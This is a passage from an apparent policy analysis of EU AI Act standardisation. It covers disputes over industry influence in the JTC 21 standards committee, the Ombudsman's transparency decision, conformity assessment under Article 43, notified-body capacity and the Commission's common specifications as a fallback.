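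### The dispute over who writes the rules

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the bodies setting AI standards are "heavily skewed towards the tech industry". The group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open up the committee's minutes and working documents.

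Two rulings by the Court of Justice support part of this argument. In 2016 the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The European Commission replies that these rulings do not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited. The European Ombudsman noted in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

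The committee's defenders also dispute the claim that industry dominates it. A survey launched in March 2025 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's members. A small-business association leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk, quality and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness and publishes a newsletter about the work. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer body ANEC reports that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

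The survey may understate industry's influence. "Independent" experts may include consultants with clients in the industry, and a company that pays several people to attend every meeting can have more influence than its share of the membership suggests. Outsiders cannot check the experts' affiliations because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no access to their other affiliations either.

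The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites the standards bodies' code of conduct as a safeguard for transparency. The same code restricts participants from revealing who else attended a meeting or whom they work for. Such rules can help people speak freely, but they make it harder to answer the charge of industry dominance.

The Commission's best argument is that its rules for expert groups would exclude too many people from JTC 21. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would keep out companies that build AI and know how it fails. But JTC 21 could publish affiliations without excluding anyone. The Commission also argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. This supports withholding drafts more than it supports withholding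 a list of names.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, and announced that request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

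Legislators could now make such openness compulsory, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one that governs European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

### Who assesses the product before sale

Article 43 makes the assessor depend on the type of system. Cars and machines follow their own laws:

| System | Assessor before sale |
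|---|---|
| AI in power, water, traffic or digital infrastructure | The supplier |
| Biometric system | The supplier if it fully applies cited standards or common specifications, otherwise a notified body |
| AI in a Section A product, such as a lift | The maker or a notified body, as the product law provides |
| Industrial robot | Usually the maker, but a notified body for some learned safety functions |
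| Automated car | The type-approval authority |

When an infrastructure supplier assesses itself, it checks its quality management against Article 17 and its technical file against Articles 8 to 15. It also checks that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

The gas supplier can assess itself with or without harmonised standards, but some Section A manufacturers can do so only with standards or common specifications that cover all of Articles 8 to 15. If neither is available in August 2028, those manufacturers will need a notified body, which will increase the demand for outside assessors.

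### Whether there will be enough notified bodies

A body that already assesses lifts or medical devices may also assess the AI in them for a limited time, provided its existing designation included checks of its independence and competence. The preamble to the Omnibus limits this power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, and Article 43 requires such bodies to apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The obligations for Annex I products begin more than six months later, on 2 August 2028. The temporary power may therefore expire before most manufacturers need it, although Article 43 itself does not state that the power ends on the application deadline.

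To speed up designation, the European Union introduced a single application for bodies that want to work under both the Act and a product law, where the product law provides for such an application. Each designation uses codes that specify the product laws and types of AI technology a body can handle. The number of notified bodies would therefore be a poor measure of capacity. For example, a manufacturer of pressure equipment with a shutdown system based on machine learning needs a body competent in both pressure equipment and that type of AI, so it could not use one that specialises in face recognition.

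It is uncertain how many bodies will have the right combination by August 2028, partly because member states were late setting up their assessment frameworks. Notified bodies must accept a simplified form of technical documentation from small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "small mid-caps". This will save those firms work, but an assessor may have to ask for more evidence when a small firm makes a dangerous product.

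### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 allows the Commission to write technical rules itself, called common specifications, if no standards body accepts its request for a standard, or if the standard is late, does not comply with the request or does not protect fundamental rights well enough. The Commission must also not expect to be able to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but they are harder to depart from, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

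They would answer some of the complaints about JTC 21, since EU rules on access to documents apply to the Commission. But the Commission would still need engineers who know how learned systems fail, and many of them work for the companies whose influence Corporate Europe Observatory wants to limit. It would also have the same difficulty setting thresholds for very different products.

The European Commission said in its February 2026 reply that it had no plans for common specifications. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, which would help suppliers but create no presumption of conformity. It would reconsider common specifications if finished standards proved unsatisfactory, but that could be too late for infrastructure. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. If a robustness standard appeared in July 2027 and failed a review of similar length, the Commission would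 have less than two months to write and adopt a replacement. It would therefore need to start drafting well before it knew whether the standard was good enough.
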